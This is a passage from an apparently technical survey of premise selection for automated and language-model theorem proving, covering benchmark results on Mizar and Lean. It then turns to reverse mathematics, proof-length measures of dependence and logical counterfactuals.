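Excluding instances and other declarations about structure from the neighbours reduced recall on the competition-style problems from 15.0 to 0.7 per cent. So much of DAPS's advantage on these problems seems to depend on the part of the graph that records which structures each type has.

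On Mathlib, the graph and the group loss probably matter less than the large differences in the table suggest. LeanPremise has neither, yet it does far better than every reduced version of DAPS in the table. Using the text encoder alone also removes the second stage of training, and a random graph adds misleading information, which is worse than having no graph. DAPS's 11.4-point lead over LeanPremise on the held-out files is a more realistic estimate of what the graph, the loss and the extra training achieve together.

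The graph can also lead to poor suggestions. For the theorem that a prime other than 5 is not divisible by 5, DAPS suggested facts about the rational numbers, which share many structures with the natural numbers, and found none of the 17 recorded dependencies. For a theorem in a project on Brownian motion, one of the two premises needed had a name that differed from the theorem's by one letter. ReProver ranked this premise first and LeanPremise second, but DAPS left it out of its first 32 suggestions.

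### New terminology in Mizar

A selector that depends on the names of symbols should do badly when people add new concepts to a library. Jakubův and colleagues ran a large test of this kind, but for a different task. They gave the prover, E, the premises from the human proof, so it didn't have to select any. As E derives consequences, it has to choose which one to work with next. Their system, ENIGMA, guides that choice using models trained on earlier proofs to predict which consequences will be useful.

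These models ignore the names of symbols. One kind replaces each symbol with its number of arguments, so union and intersection look the same. The other is a graph neural network that also receives the prover's starting formulas, which show how the problem uses each symbol.

Jakubův and colleagues trained ENIGMA on one version of the Mizar library, then ran it for two minutes per theorem on a later version with 242 new articles. More than half of the new theorems contain new terminology.

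| Theorems | Number | Proved by E | Proved by E with ENIGMA | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version of the library | 57,880 | 22,119 | 34,528 | 56.1% |
| New articles only | 13,370 | 3,751 | 5,934 | 58.2% |

The new theorems were harder for both systems. ENIGMA's gain fell from 21 to 16 percentage points, but its relative gain was as large as before. This is strong evidence against memorisation, because ENIGMA had trained on many of the old theorems and none of the new ones.

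The result may not extend to premise selection. To guide a search, a model has to recognise promising steps among the formulas already in the search, and the patterns of good steps may be much the same in every subject. To select premises, it has to find a few useful results in a whole library, where knowing the subject helps a great deal. Jakubův and colleagues also used their graph network to select premises, but tested it only on random theorems from the old library.

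### Common and rare premises

Chen and colleagues also measured how the frequency of a premise affects a selector's chance of finding it. They grouped premises by how many test targets use them, then checked whether each of a target's recorded dependencies was among the selector's first 32 suggestions for that target. The table gives the results for the held-out files.

| Selector | Most common premises | Rarest premises |
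|---|---|---|
| DAPS | 91.6% | 50.1% |
| LeanPremise | 89.3% | 39.4% |

DAPS's lead is larger for rare premises, but how often a premise is used matters far more than the choice of selector. On random theorems, DAPS and LeanPremise were about equal, with LeanPremise slightly ahead for both the most common premises and those that only one target uses. Rarity is measured over the 1,000 test targets, so some rare premises may have many uses in the training data.

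The high figures for common premises fit both explanations, since a selector can learn to suggest popular results without learning much about the target. Rare premises are a better test. LeanPremise found almost two fifths of them for targets in unfamiliar files, and it uses no graph that could have leaked the answers. Neither popularity nor copying from theorems in the same file is likely to explain this. For theorems written in the style of a library, the evidence therefore favours the view that selectors have learned some mathematics, although the steep fall in the share of premises found, from common to rare, suggests that they also rely heavily on popularity.

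The evidence from competition problems suggests that learned relevance reflects habitual use. LeanPremise found almost nothing on these problems, and what DAPS added seems to be largely routine material. The question is still open for premises that no proof has used, because neither ReProver's recall nor the hammer's results on new projects separate these premises from familiar ones.

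## Whether better selection leads to more proofs

Recall is only indirect evidence of usefulness, so researchers also compare selectors by running the same prover, with the same time limit, on the premises each one suggests.

### The same theorems with different premises

Alama and colleagues built the MPTP2078 benchmark from the 2,078 Mizar theorems on which they tested their kernel method. Each theorem has two main versions. The *chainy* version gives the prover every earlier result, 1,976.5 on average, and the *bushy* version gives it only the minimal dependencies of the stored proof, 31.5 on average. With ten seconds per problem, Vampire solved 26.4 per cent of the chainy problems and 53.2 per cent of the bushy ones.

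Vampire's standard settings already apply the SInE filter, which selects premises by their symbols alone, to long lists. The comparison is therefore between that filter's selection and the premises of a human proof. The advantage of the human premises seems to grow with the size of the library. Alama and colleagues cite a test on the whole Mizar library in which Vampire proved 14 per cent of the theorems when given all earlier results and 39 per cent when given the premises of the stored proofs.

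A third version of the benchmark uses an older estimate of the dependencies that includes more premises, 74 per theorem. Vampire solved 49.2 per cent of these problems. Cutting the list from 1,976.5 premises to 74 raised the success rate by almost 23 percentage points, and cutting it from 74 to 31.5 added only four more. Evidently, a selector can include a few dozen useless premises with little loss if it also finds the ones needed for the proof.

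With the first 60 suggestions from the kernel method, Vampire solved 38.3 per cent of the problems, a little under halfway from the chainy result to the bushy one. Even if the method had predicted the stored premises perfectly, Vampire would have left almost half of the theorems unproved. It might prove some of these more easily from other premises, but the rest need a stronger prover or more time.

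### How closely proofs follow recall

Alama and colleagues also compared the suggestions with the stored proofs. On average, the first 50 suggestions from the kernel method contained 88 per cent of a proof's dependencies, and those from naive Bayes contained about 80 per cent. Recall was thus about a tenth higher with the kernel method, and Vampire also solved about a tenth more problems with it.

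The reason Vampire found so many proofs from incomplete lists is less clear. If a selector found each of 32 dependencies independently with a probability of 88 per cent, it would find all of them for fewer than two theorems in a hundred, yet Vampire proved 38 in a hundred. This may be partly because the selector's misses are concentrated in a minority of theorems. Provers can also find proofs without many of the recorded dependencies. Kaliszyk and Urban (2013), in a study of the whole Mizar library, note that provers typically don't use many of the background facts that Mizar's checker needs.

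In Lean, the number of theorems proved tracks recall less closely. Zhu and colleagues ran their hammer on 500 held-out Mathlib theorems with premises from several sources. The hammer combines Aesop, a Lean tactic that searches for a proof by applying rules, with the external prover Zipperposition, which was limited to ten seconds per call. The third column of the table gives results for the standard settings, which use both parts in full. The last column counts a theorem if at least one of four settings proved it.

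| Source of premises | Recall@32 | Proved, standard settings | Proved by any of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| ReProver | 38.7% | 12.0% | 22.3% |
| MePo | 42.1% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| LeanPremise | 72.7% | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Recorded dependencies | 100% | 41.0% | 43.0% |

LeanPremise's recall is 1.7 times MePo's, but the hammer proves only 1.2 times as many theorems with LeanPremise's suggestions as with MePo's. ReProver's recall is close to MePo's, yet under the standard settings the hammer proves fewer theorems with ReProver's suggestions than with no premises.

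ReProver's suggestions lowered the share of theorems proved from 16.9 to 11.4 per cent when Aesop worked without the outside prover, but raised it from 9.4 to 12.9 per cent when the outside prover worked without Aesop. The drop comes from Aesop, which treats every suggestion as a rule it may apply, so bad suggestions probably use up its time on steps that lead nowhere. Recall is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict whether suggestions will help or hurt.

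Zhu and colleagues' tests of their training method also show that recall can fall sharply with little change in the number of theorems proved. When they trained a smaller version of LeanPremise without random negative examples, its Recall@32 fell by 12.4 points, but the share of theorems proved in at least one setting fell by only 0.8 points, or four theorems out of 500. When they left mislabelled pairs in the loss, recall fell by 2.3 points and the hammer proved four more theorems, an increase they attributed to chance.

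One reason for this weak response is that the hammer could not prove many theorems even with the right premises. Given the recorded dependencies, it proved only 43.0 per cent. Some of the remaining theorems require induction or arithmetic, which the hammer's search does not support, and others use features of Lean's logic that are hard to translate for the outside prover. Another reason is that a selector with low recall can still find the few premises that matter for a particular theorem. LeanPremise and MePo together led to proofs of 37.6 per cent of the theorems, including about twenty that were not proved with LeanPremise alone.

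### Ten years of progress on Mizar

Over longer periods, selectors and provers have improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In 2012 Kaliszyk and Urban's system proved 39 per cent of the Flyspeck theorems without human help, and by 2013 a later version reached 47 per cent. For the whole Mizar library, the best result before 2013 was 18 per cent. That year Kaliszyk and Urban proved 40.6 per cent of its 57,897 theorems by running 14 combinations of selector and prover in parallel for 30 seconds each. In 2023 Jakubův and colleagues proved 58.4 per cent of a held-out sample from the same version of the library, using the same total of 420 seconds of processor time.

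Much of the 2013 result came from using a variety of combinations. The best single one proved 27.3 per cent of the theorems, and the other thirteen added 13.3 points. The combinations differed in how they compared theorems, which prover they used, and how many premises they gave it, from 64 to 1,024.

Kaliszyk and Urban also ran a test that helps to separate the effect of selection from that of proving. Their best combination proved 1,059 of the 2,061 theorems in their version of the library that correspond to MPTP2078. They also gave the best new selector's suggestions to the version of Vampire that Alama and colleagues had used. With a five-second limit, Vampire proved 726 theorems, about as many as it had proved with the older kernel method and lists of the same length. So on these theorems, the fast selectors of 2013 had only caught up with the slower kernel method. The rest of the improvement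 came from a better prover and more time.

The published figures allow a rough breakdown of the gain from 2013 to 2023. Each row of the table combines several selections and uses 420 seconds in total. The researchers chose the combinations using the same samples of theorems on which they report results, so the figures are a few points higher than they would be on new theorems.

| Selectors | Provers | Theorems proved |
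|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Vampire, E and Z3 | 44.1% |
| 2023 | E, standard settings | 49.4% |
| 2023 | Vampire, standard settings | 53.0% |
| 2023 | E with ENIGMA's graph network | 57.7% |

ENIGMA, which guides the prover's search, accounts for between four and five of the 13.6 points between the first row and the last. The other nine came from newer selectors and newer versions of ordinary provers, and the figures do not separate their contributions. The new prover versions could account for a substantial share, since Kaliszyk and Urban report that an earlier upgrade of Vampire alone made it 16 per cent stronger on Mizar.

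The split is also rough because better provers improve selectors by finding more proofs to train them on. Jakubův and colleagues trained their selectors on about six times as much proof data as was available in 2013, and ENIGMA had found many of those proofs. The clearest evidence for selection is that when they kept the prover fixed and replaced k-NN with a graph network, the number of solved problems rose by 25 per cent.

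Premise selection could still improve. The strongest single version of ENIGMA proved 56.4 per cent of theorems in 30 seconds when given the premises used in the human proofs, while the strongest version that relied on a selector proved about 40 per cent in the same time.

The percentage of theorems proved can also overstate how much work a prover could take over. In 2013, provers could prove more than half of the named Mizar theorems if either a human or a program chose the premises. The human proofs of these theorems made up only 23.2 per cent of all lines of proof, because most of them were short.

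### Premises for language models

Language models can prove theorems without a supplied list of premises. According to Chen and colleagues, specialised models such as Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 rely on what they have memorised and on intermediate results they generate themselves. Chen and colleagues gave both models lists of premises for the test problems in miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems stated in Lean. Each model received its list once, at the start, and then wrote whole proofs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within four attempts.

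| Source of premises | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 48.2 |
| LeanPremise | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| ReProver | 50.0 | 48.7 |
| LeanExplore, a search engine for Lean | 52.4 | 48.7 |
| DAPS | 54.0 | 49.1 |

Goedel-Prover scored one point lower with premises from LeanPremise, a strong selector on Mathlib, than with no premises, but DeepSeek-Prover got its best result with them. With a single attempt at each problem, both models scored about a point higher with LeanPremise's suggestions than without. One point is only two or three of the 244 problems, so these differences may well be due to chance.

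Goedel-Prover's four-point gain from DAPS is more substantial, though small compared with the difference in recall. On another set of competition-style problems, DAPS found seven times the share of recorded dependencies that LeanPremise found. For DeepSeek-Prover, the gain from DAPS shrank from four points with one attempt to less than one point with four, so extra attempts provided much of the same benefit as the premises. Chen and colleagues conclude that success depends on both the premises and the prover's ability to use them. Neither model had learned to work from a supplied list, and a model trained to do so might gain more.

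Chen and colleagues also gave premises to four general-purpose language models, which wrote proofs of olympiad problems in ordinary language. An automatic grader gave all four their highest marks when DAPS suggested the premises. However, the comparison includes no scores without premises, so it cannot show whether the suggestions were better than none.

Library search has made a much larger difference where problems build on the library and the model can search again after a failed attempt. *LeanSearch v2* includes a test on FATE-H, a set of 100 graduate-level algebra problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a proof and Lean checked it. After each failure, the model tried again with the error messages and new search results, for up to eight rounds. Only the search tool differed between runs.

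| Search tool | FATE-H (100 problems) | Recent Mathlib theorems (50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| LeanStateSearch | 7 | 3 |
| LeanFinder | 12 | 5 |
| LeanSearch v2, single queries | 14 | 5 |
| INF-X-Retriever | 16 | 5 |
| LeanSearch v2, with proof sketches | 20 | 7 |

The rise from 4 to 20 is far too large to be due to chance, but the lead of four problems over INF-X-Retriever could be. The tools also differed in when they supplied premises. LeanFinder and the single-query version of LeanSearch v2 did so only after a failed attempt, whereas INF-X-Retriever and the version with sketches also did so before the first attempt.

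In this test, the number of solved problems did rise with recall. On the benchmark of complete proof routes, the first ten suggestions from LeanStateSearch, INF-X-Retriever and LeanSearch v2 with sketches hit 9.3, 28.2 and 46.1 per cent of the premise groups. The same three tools led to 7, 16 and 20 solved problems on FATE-H. The step from 9.3 to 28.2 per cent brought nine extra proofs, while the step from 28.2 to 46.1 per cent brought four.

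Xu and colleagues ran a similar test with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and up to 32 rounds. After a failed attempt, the model could send five queries, each returning up to 50 results. The table shows how many problems the model solved with the simplest version of each search tool. The last column gives the cost of the whole run with LeanGraphSearch, including failures, as a multiple of the cost without search.

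| Problems | No search | LeanSearch v2 | LeanGraphSearch | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-H (100) | 47 | 70 | 71 | 1.09 |
| Recent Mathlib theorems (50) | 23 | 39 | 41 | 0.78 |
| Olympiad, basic (30) | 16 | 18 | 21 | 1.40 |
| Olympiad, advanced (30) | 8 | 9 | 10 | 1.88 |
| All (210) | 94 | 136 | 143 | – |

Search raised the number of solved problems by about half, and nearly all the gain came from the algebra problems and the Mathlib theorems. Olympiad problems usually need clever use of elementary facts, which the model probably knows already. After eight rounds, Gemini solved fewer of the advanced olympiad problems with search (four or five) than without it (seven), although these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

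The choice of search tool mattered much less than having one. LeanGraphSearch beat LeanSearch v2 by 12 percentage points at finding single declarations, but it led to only seven more proofs out of 210. When both tools included a proof-planning step before the search, LeanSearch v2 was slightly ahead, solving 145 problems to 143. When the model also received a record of its repeated failures, LeanGraphSearch led by 151 to 142.

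### Searching again or proving it again

These results bear on an objection to improving selectors. *LeanSearch v2* concedes that a capable *agent*, a language model that chooses its own actions over many steps, can make up for a weak search tool by rewording its queries, or avoid searching by proving the lemmas it needs. The paper cites several strong systems as evidence, including Aristotle, Seed-Prover 1.5 and Numina-Lean-Agent. If the objection is right, a better ranking will matter less as provers improve.

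Xu and colleagues' results on FATE-H allow a partial test, because they show how many problems Gemini had solved at three points.

| Search tool | After 8 rounds | After 16 rounds | After 32 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 42 | 47 |
| LeanSearch v2 | 49 | 61 | 70 |
| LeanGraphSearch | 53 | 69 | 71 |

LeanGraphSearch was eight problems ahead of LeanSearch v2 after 16 rounds but only one ahead after 32. The lead would shrink like this if an agent can make up for a weaker tool by searching again. But with planning and a record of failures, LeanGraphSearch was nine problems ahead after 16 rounds and still eight ahead after 32.

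Proving missing lemmas worked less well than searching for them. Without search, Gemini could still prove any lemma it needed as part of its own proof, but in 32 rounds it solved 47 problems, fewer than it had solved after eight rounds with either search tool.

*LeanSearch v2* replies that success is not the only aim. A proof that Lean accepts may still be long and repeat arguments already in Mathlib, and Mathlib's guidelines discourage such duplication. An agent that doesn't find existing lemmas also has to prove them again for each new problem that needs them.

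An example from Mizar shows how much reuse can shorten a proof. The human proof of the theorem REARRAN1:24 is 534 lines long and repeats the whole argument for an earlier theorem with small changes. Kaliszyk and Urban's system found a proof with only five dependencies, using the earlier theorem directly, together with a symmetry between the concepts in the two statements. The people who wrote the Mizar proof had probably noticed the symmetry but had not found a concise way to use it.

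Reuse also makes proofs cheaper to find, but only for some problems. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, LeanGraphSearch reduced the cost per solved problem by 56 per cent on the Mathlib theorems and by 28 per cent on FATE-H, but raised it by 7 per cent on the basic olympiad problems and by half on the advanced ones. The reply is therefore strongest for mathematics that builds on a library, where search also led to the most additional proofs.

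In both of these tests, one model worked on one theorem at a time in a simple loop. *LeanSearch v2* states that the effect of its search tool is unexplored inside highly capable agents and on projects that formalise a whole body of work. A stronger model may remember more of Mathlib and so gain less from searching it. But in a large project, most of the useful lemmas may be ones the agents have recently proved, which a model cannot remember from its training.

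## Dependence measured by what can be proved, and how briefly

The usefulness of a premise depends on the prover, its time limit and the other premises it has. Defining dependence by logic alone, so that B depends on A if A implies B, would make every theorem depend on every other. If B can be proved from a set of axioms, so can "if A, then B" for every statement A, related or not. For example, given the usual axioms of mathematics, Pythagoras's theorem implies that there are infinitely many primes, and the converse also holds.

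### Weakening the axioms

Reverse mathematics, a programme that the logician Harvey Friedman set out in 1974, avoids this problem by starting from weaker axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024) introduces the method with an example from geometry. Given Euclid's other axioms, the parallel postulate and Pythagoras's theorem imply each other. This equivalence is informative because those other axioms alone prove neither statement.

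The weak axioms form the *base theory*, usually RCA₀. This theory is about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, and it represents each real number as such a set. It includes basic arithmetic, a limited form of induction, and an axiom scheme under which a set exists if a program could decide its membership, possibly by consulting sets that already exist.

A stronger principle, *arithmetical comprehension*, is that the set of all n with a given property exists whenever a formula can define the property by quantifying only over numbers. "Program n eventually halts" is such a property, because it means there is a number of steps after which the program stops. No program can decide which programs halt, so RCA₀ does not prove that the set of halting programs exists.

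The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem states that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. It is equivalent to arithmetical comprehension over RCA₀.

Arithmetical comprehension proves that every sequence between 0 and 1 has a convergent subsequence. The proof repeatedly cuts the interval in half, each time keeping a half that contains infinitely many terms, as at least one must. Picking a later term from each successive interval gives the convergent subsequence. The difficulty is knowing which halves contain infinitely many terms. A half does if, after every position n in the sequence, there is a later term in that half. This condition quantifies only over numbers, so arithmetical comprehension supplies the set of intervals that satisfy it.

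**From the theorem to comprehension.** This direction, called a *reversal*, uses a sequence of the kind that Ernst Specker constructed in 1949. Let f(0), f(1), f(2), … be a computable list of the halting programs without repeats, and let

xₙ = 2^(−f(0)−1) + 2^(−f(1)−1) + … + 2^(−f(n)−1).

The sequence increases and never exceeds 1. By the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, some subsequence has a limit c, and since the sequence is increasing, c is the limit of the whole sequence. To decide whether program k halts, we compute terms until c − xₙ is less than 2^(−k−1). If k appeared later in the list, it would add 2^(−k−1) and push the sequence above c, so k halts only if it is among f(0), …, f(n). A program with access to c can therefore decide which programs halt, and RCA₀ then proves that the set of halting programs exists. The same argument works for any list without repeats, which is enough to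 derive full arithmetical comprehension.

Dependence in this sense can run in only one direction. RCA₀ proves the intermediate value theorem, that a continuous function on an interval takes every value between any two of its values. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem therefore trivially implies the intermediate value theorem, but the converse fails.

A reversal covers every proof of a theorem, whereas a recorded dependency belongs to only one. Any premises that prove the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem must, together with RCA₀, imply arithmetical comprehension. This is also stronger than membership in a minimal set, which means only that one particular set of premises no longer proves the theorem without the result. But a reversal doesn't indicate which lemmas to look up. Alama and colleagues suggested that automated reasoning over formal libraries could become a tool for reverse mathematics. They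 cite two early studies based on the Mizar library, including Robert Solovay's work on how Tarski's axiom, a strong axiom of set theory, relates to the axiom of choice.

### Five large classes

Which theorems count as equivalent depends on the base theory. RCA₀ proves both the intermediate value theorem and a version of the Baire category theorem, so they are trivially equivalent over RCA₀. If the base included arithmetical comprehension, the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem would be equivalent to them too. Researchers also adapt the base to the subject. For example, *On two recent extensions of the Big Five of Reverse Mathematics* (2024) sometimes adds a weak form of the axiom of choice to its base theory.

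Even over RCA₀, the method separates theorems only coarsely. *Set existence principles and closure conditions* (2018) cites an estimate by the logician Stephen Simpson that hundreds of theorems fall into just five classes, known as the Big Five. The class of arithmetical comprehension includes the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem and the theorems that every countable vector space over a countable field has a basis and that every countable commutative ring has a maximal ideal. Each implies the others over RCA₀, but a selector that offered the ring theorem as a premise for proving Bolzano–Weierstrass would hardly help a prover.

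Some theorems lie outside the five classes. One is Ramsey's theorem for pairs, which states that if one colours every pair of natural numbers red or blue, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs in one colour. RCA₀ doesn't prove this theorem, and the theorem doesn't imply arithmetical comprehension. Normann and Sanders (2022), in *The Biggest Five of Reverse Mathematics*, placed many theorems about discontinuous functions in the five classes, but found that slight variations of these theorems fall far outside them. According to *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016), it is unclear whether the classes reflect something deep or only a bias in the statements mathematicians study.

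Counting the axioms that separate two theories doesn't give a finer scale, because the count is nearly always 0, 1, 2 or infinite. *Distances between formal theories* (2018) defines the distance between two sets of axioms as the number of axioms one must add or remove to get from one to the other, treating sets with the same consequences as identical. Any finite set of axioms can be joined by "and" into one axiom, so replacing one finite set with another takes at most one removal and one addition.

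### Proof length as a distance

Length gives a finer scale. Two theorems may both follow from the axioms, but one may have a much shorter proof if the other is available. Let D(T ⊢ B) be the length of the shortest proof of B from the axioms T. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and colleagues (2015), in *Rare Speed-up in Automatic Theorem Proving Reveals Tradeoff*, define a *speed-up* which, for a single added theorem A, is

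δ(A, B) = 1 − D(T + A ⊢ B) / D(T ⊢ B).

If A doesn't help prove B at all, δ(A, B) is 0. If A reduces the shortest proof of B from 10,000 steps to 500, δ(A, B) is 0.95, and B is near A. But A need not be near B. If B reduces the shortest proof of A only from 9,800 steps to 9,700, δ(B, A) is about 0.01.

When A is itself a theorem, it can shorten the proof of B by at most the length of its own shortest proof, because one can always prove A first and then use it. A lemma with a ten-step proof therefore saves at most ten steps, even if the proof of B cites it a hundred times. The library records such a lemma as a dependency, but by this measure it hardly matters to any long theorem.

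The two relations also differ in direction. RELAT_1:7 and RELAT_1:8 are near each other by proof length, but the library records only that RELAT_1:8 depends on RELAT_1:7. D also refers to the shortest proof, regardless of which proof the library stores. Euclid's proof and Hillel Furstenberg's topological proof that there are infinitely many primes cite very different results, although *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) found that their computational content is identical.

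For shortest proofs, δ is never negative, since a proof can ignore an extra axiom. Real provers don't always find the shortest proof. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues gave two provers random problems in propositional logic, with and without extra theorems as axioms. With the prover APROS, the extra theorems shortened the proof in 632 of 5,763 provable cases and lengthened it in 564. Many of the shortened cases were trivial, because the target itself was among the added axioms. With Prover9, on a set of 6,680 problems without the connective "or", the extra theorems shortened the proof in 312 cases and lengthened it in none. Proof length therefore tracks usefulness most closely for an ideal prover that always finds the shortest proof.

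### How much the length depends on the system

The length of a proof also depends on the proof system. Daoud and Pakhomov (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, note that the standard proof systems for first-order logic can simulate one another with a polynomial increase in length, so a proof of m symbols in one system becomes a proof of at most C·mᵈ symbols in another, for fixed C and d. If d is 2, a proof of 1,000 symbols might grow to a million. This growth could change which of two proofs is shorter if they have 1,000 and 2,000 symbols, but not if they have 1,000 and 2^1,000. In propositional logic, some proofs are exponentially longer in resolution, a weaker system from which provers like E and Vampire developed, than in ordinary textbook systems.

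The choice of axioms can affect how long a proof must be, even when it doesn't affect what can be proved. Daoud and Pakhomov compare two sets of axioms for the natural numbers with addition but no general multiplication. Both prove exactly the true statements. One has induction for every formula, and the other has a separate axiom for each prime p, which says that every number leaves one of the remainders 0 to p − 1 when divided by p. With induction, the statement that every number can be divided with remainder by every positive number up to 2^(2ⁿ) has a proof whose length grows only polynomially in n. With the other set, any proof of this statement must include the axiom for some prime larger than 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹). For n = 10, that axiom alone has more than 10¹⁵⁴ symbols.

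Kurt Gödel's *speed-up theorem* of 1936 shows there is no general limit to such differences. Let Z₁ be arithmetic with variables for numbers only, Z₂ the version that adds variables for sets of numbers, Z₃ the version that adds variables for sets of such sets, and so on. For every computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of Zᵢ has a proof of some length m in Zᵢ₊₁ but no proof shorter than f(m) in Zᵢ. Gödel published no proof. Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994) gave the first publicly known proof for the case where length is counted in steps and the systems use the ordinary symbols for addition and multiplication.

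*Speedup for Presburger Arithmetic* (Daoud and Pakhomov, 2025) traces a related result to work by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski. If a theory T contains enough arithmetic and does not prove A, then no computable function limits how much adding A as an axiom can shorten proofs. The theorems whose proofs shrink this much can have the form "A or C". With A as an axiom, each takes one step to prove, whatever C is. Without A, one has to derive C from "not A", and no computable function limits how long that takes. If one did, a program could decide what follows from T and "not A" by checking all proofs up to the limit, which is impossible for theories with this much arithmetic. So "A or C" can be extremely near A by this measure even if C has nothing to do with A.

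Two theories can also prove the same statements but need proofs of very different lengths. RCA₀ with arithmetical comprehension proves exactly the same statements about numbers as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. But Pavel Pudlák showed that some of these statements have shorter proofs in the first theory than in PA, with a reduction on the scale of the sequence 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, …, in which each term is 2 to the power of the one before.

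### If this theorem were false

We can also ask whether B would be false if A were false. For theorems, such *logical counterfactuals* have the original difficulty. If the axioms prove A, they refute "not A", and because a contradiction implies everything, they prove both "if not A, then B" and "if not A, then not B".

At a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if φ, then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ, then not ψ", then ψ is what would really follow if φ were true. He left "much shorter" and "really follow" informal. The rule gives a sensible answer for RELAT_1:7. If R had a pair outside dom R × rng R, the intersection in RELAT_1:8 would lack that pair, so RELAT_1:8 would be false too. A proof that RELAT_1:8 would still be true would first have to refute the assumption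 from the definitions.

Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample, which he sets out in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. It involves two programs, here named Act and Pay:

- Act searches for a proof in PA that "if Act = 1, then Pay = 10". If there is one, Act outputs 1, and otherwise 2.
- Pay outputs 5 if Act = 2. If Act = 1, Pay outputs 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't.

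PA is consistent, so it seems clear that Pay would be 10 if Act were 1. But PA proves that if Act = 1, then Pay = 0. Suppose, within PA, that Act = 1 and Pay is not 0.

1. Since Pay is not 0, PA is consistent.
2. Since Act = 1, the search succeeded, so PA proves "if Act = 1, then Pay = 10".
3. PA can check that the search succeeded, so PA also proves that Act = 1.
4. PA therefore proves that Act = 1 and Pay = 10. Because it is consistent, it cannot refute the supposition that Act = 1 and Pay is not 0.
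5. So PA together with the supposition proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that.
6. PA therefore refutes the supposition, which means it proves that if Act = 1, then Pay = 0.

PA has no proof of the opposite, that if Act = 1, then Pay is not 0. By the conjecture, a different output from the program would make Pay 0 and PA inconsistent. One might object that the conjecture compares two proofs and only one exists here. Eisenstat answers this by limiting the search to proofs of length n. PA can then prove "if Act = 1, then Pay = 10" by running the program, but that proof is longer than n, while the proof of "if Act = 1, then Pay = 0" has a length of order log n.

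Eisenstat thinks the problem is in step 2, which reasons from the program's output back to the search that caused it. That inference is logically valid, but a counterfactual about an action should change the action's effects, not its causes.

### The revised conjecture

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the idea by adding the facts that should stay fixed. Let S be a set of axioms, possibly inconsistent, and let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S. The *valuation* of φ is

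ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)).

If φ has a proof of length 100 and its negation has one of length 9,900, ν(φ) is 0.99. In Eisenstat's example, S consists of PA, the statement that PA is consistent, and the false statement that Act = 1. Pay = 10 then has a short proof directly from the definition of Pay. Proving Pay = 0 requires the incompleteness theorem and takes longer, so the intuitive answer, Pay = 10, has the higher valuation. The revised conjecture was that high valuations identify the correct counterfactuals for programs of this kind, provided S includes enough statements of consistency.

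The valuation has the attractive property that a false assumption restricts it less if the assumption takes longer to refute. If the shortest contradiction in S has length N, every valuation lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2). Assuming that 1 + 1 = 3 leads to a contradiction almost at once, so no valuation can be close to 0 or 1. Assuming that Fermat's Last Theorem is false presumably leads to one only after a very long proof, so valuations can still be close to 0 or 1. But mathematicians reasoned sensibly in naive set theory before Bertrand Russell found its short contradiction, and the valuation doesn't capture this.

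The valuation is also not a probability. Suppose φ has a proof of length N/2, θ has an unrelated proof of length N/3, and their negations can be proved only from the contradiction, with proofs of length N. Then ν(φ) is N/(N + N/2), or 0.67. "φ and θ" has a proof of length 5N/6 and a valuation of 0.55, and "φ and not θ" has a valuation of at least 0.25. If ν were a probability, these two valuations would add up to ν(φ), but they add up to at least 0.80.

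According to an update to the post, the revised conjecture also fails, because of another counterexample by Eisenstat. In the version in the comments, S includes the statement that everything PA proves is true. Let X be a statement with no short proof or disproof, such as a claim about a very remote digit of π. If Act = 1, Pay is 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false. Act outputs 1 only if PA has a short proof that Act = 1 would make Pay 10. So if Act = 1, such a proof exists, and since everything PA proves is true, Pay = 10. This argument is short even if X is false, in which case the right answer is 0. A short proof of Pay = 0 would amount to a short disproof of X, and Eisenstat argues informally that there should be none.

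One commenter disagreed, seeing Pay = 10 as a clear consequence of the assumption. They granted that reasoning backwards from an action had defeated the original conjecture, but argued that some reasoning of this kind is necessary, because when two programs rely on the same mathematical fact, the output of one is evidence about the other only through that fact. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof-length counterfactuals into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements.

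Recorded dependencies do not solve the problem. A proof assistant would accept both of Eisenstat's arguments and record the definition of Act as a premise in each, so the dependency graph would contain the same arrow whether the proof reasoned from the search to the output or from the output to the search.

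## Dependence as a change in credence

Someone with no proof of either statement A or statement B may still treat one as evidence about the other. A person's *credence* in a statement is the probability they assign to it. The *credal dependence* of B on A is the change in a person's credence in B when they learn whether A is true.

The philosopher David Corfield gives an example in a comment on *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016). You have worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off, and you are 50 per cent sure it is right. A friend points out that if you set the height to 0, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. Let F be the statement that the formula is right, and A the statement that it is right for the ring. F implies A. Suppose you had given a probability of 0.1 to the formula being wrong but still passing this test.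 Then P(A) was 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and your credence in F rises to 0.5/0.6, or 83 per cent. If the formula had failed the test, your credence in F would have fallen to 0.

Both changes follow from one number, the covariance

c = P(A and B) − P(A) P(B).

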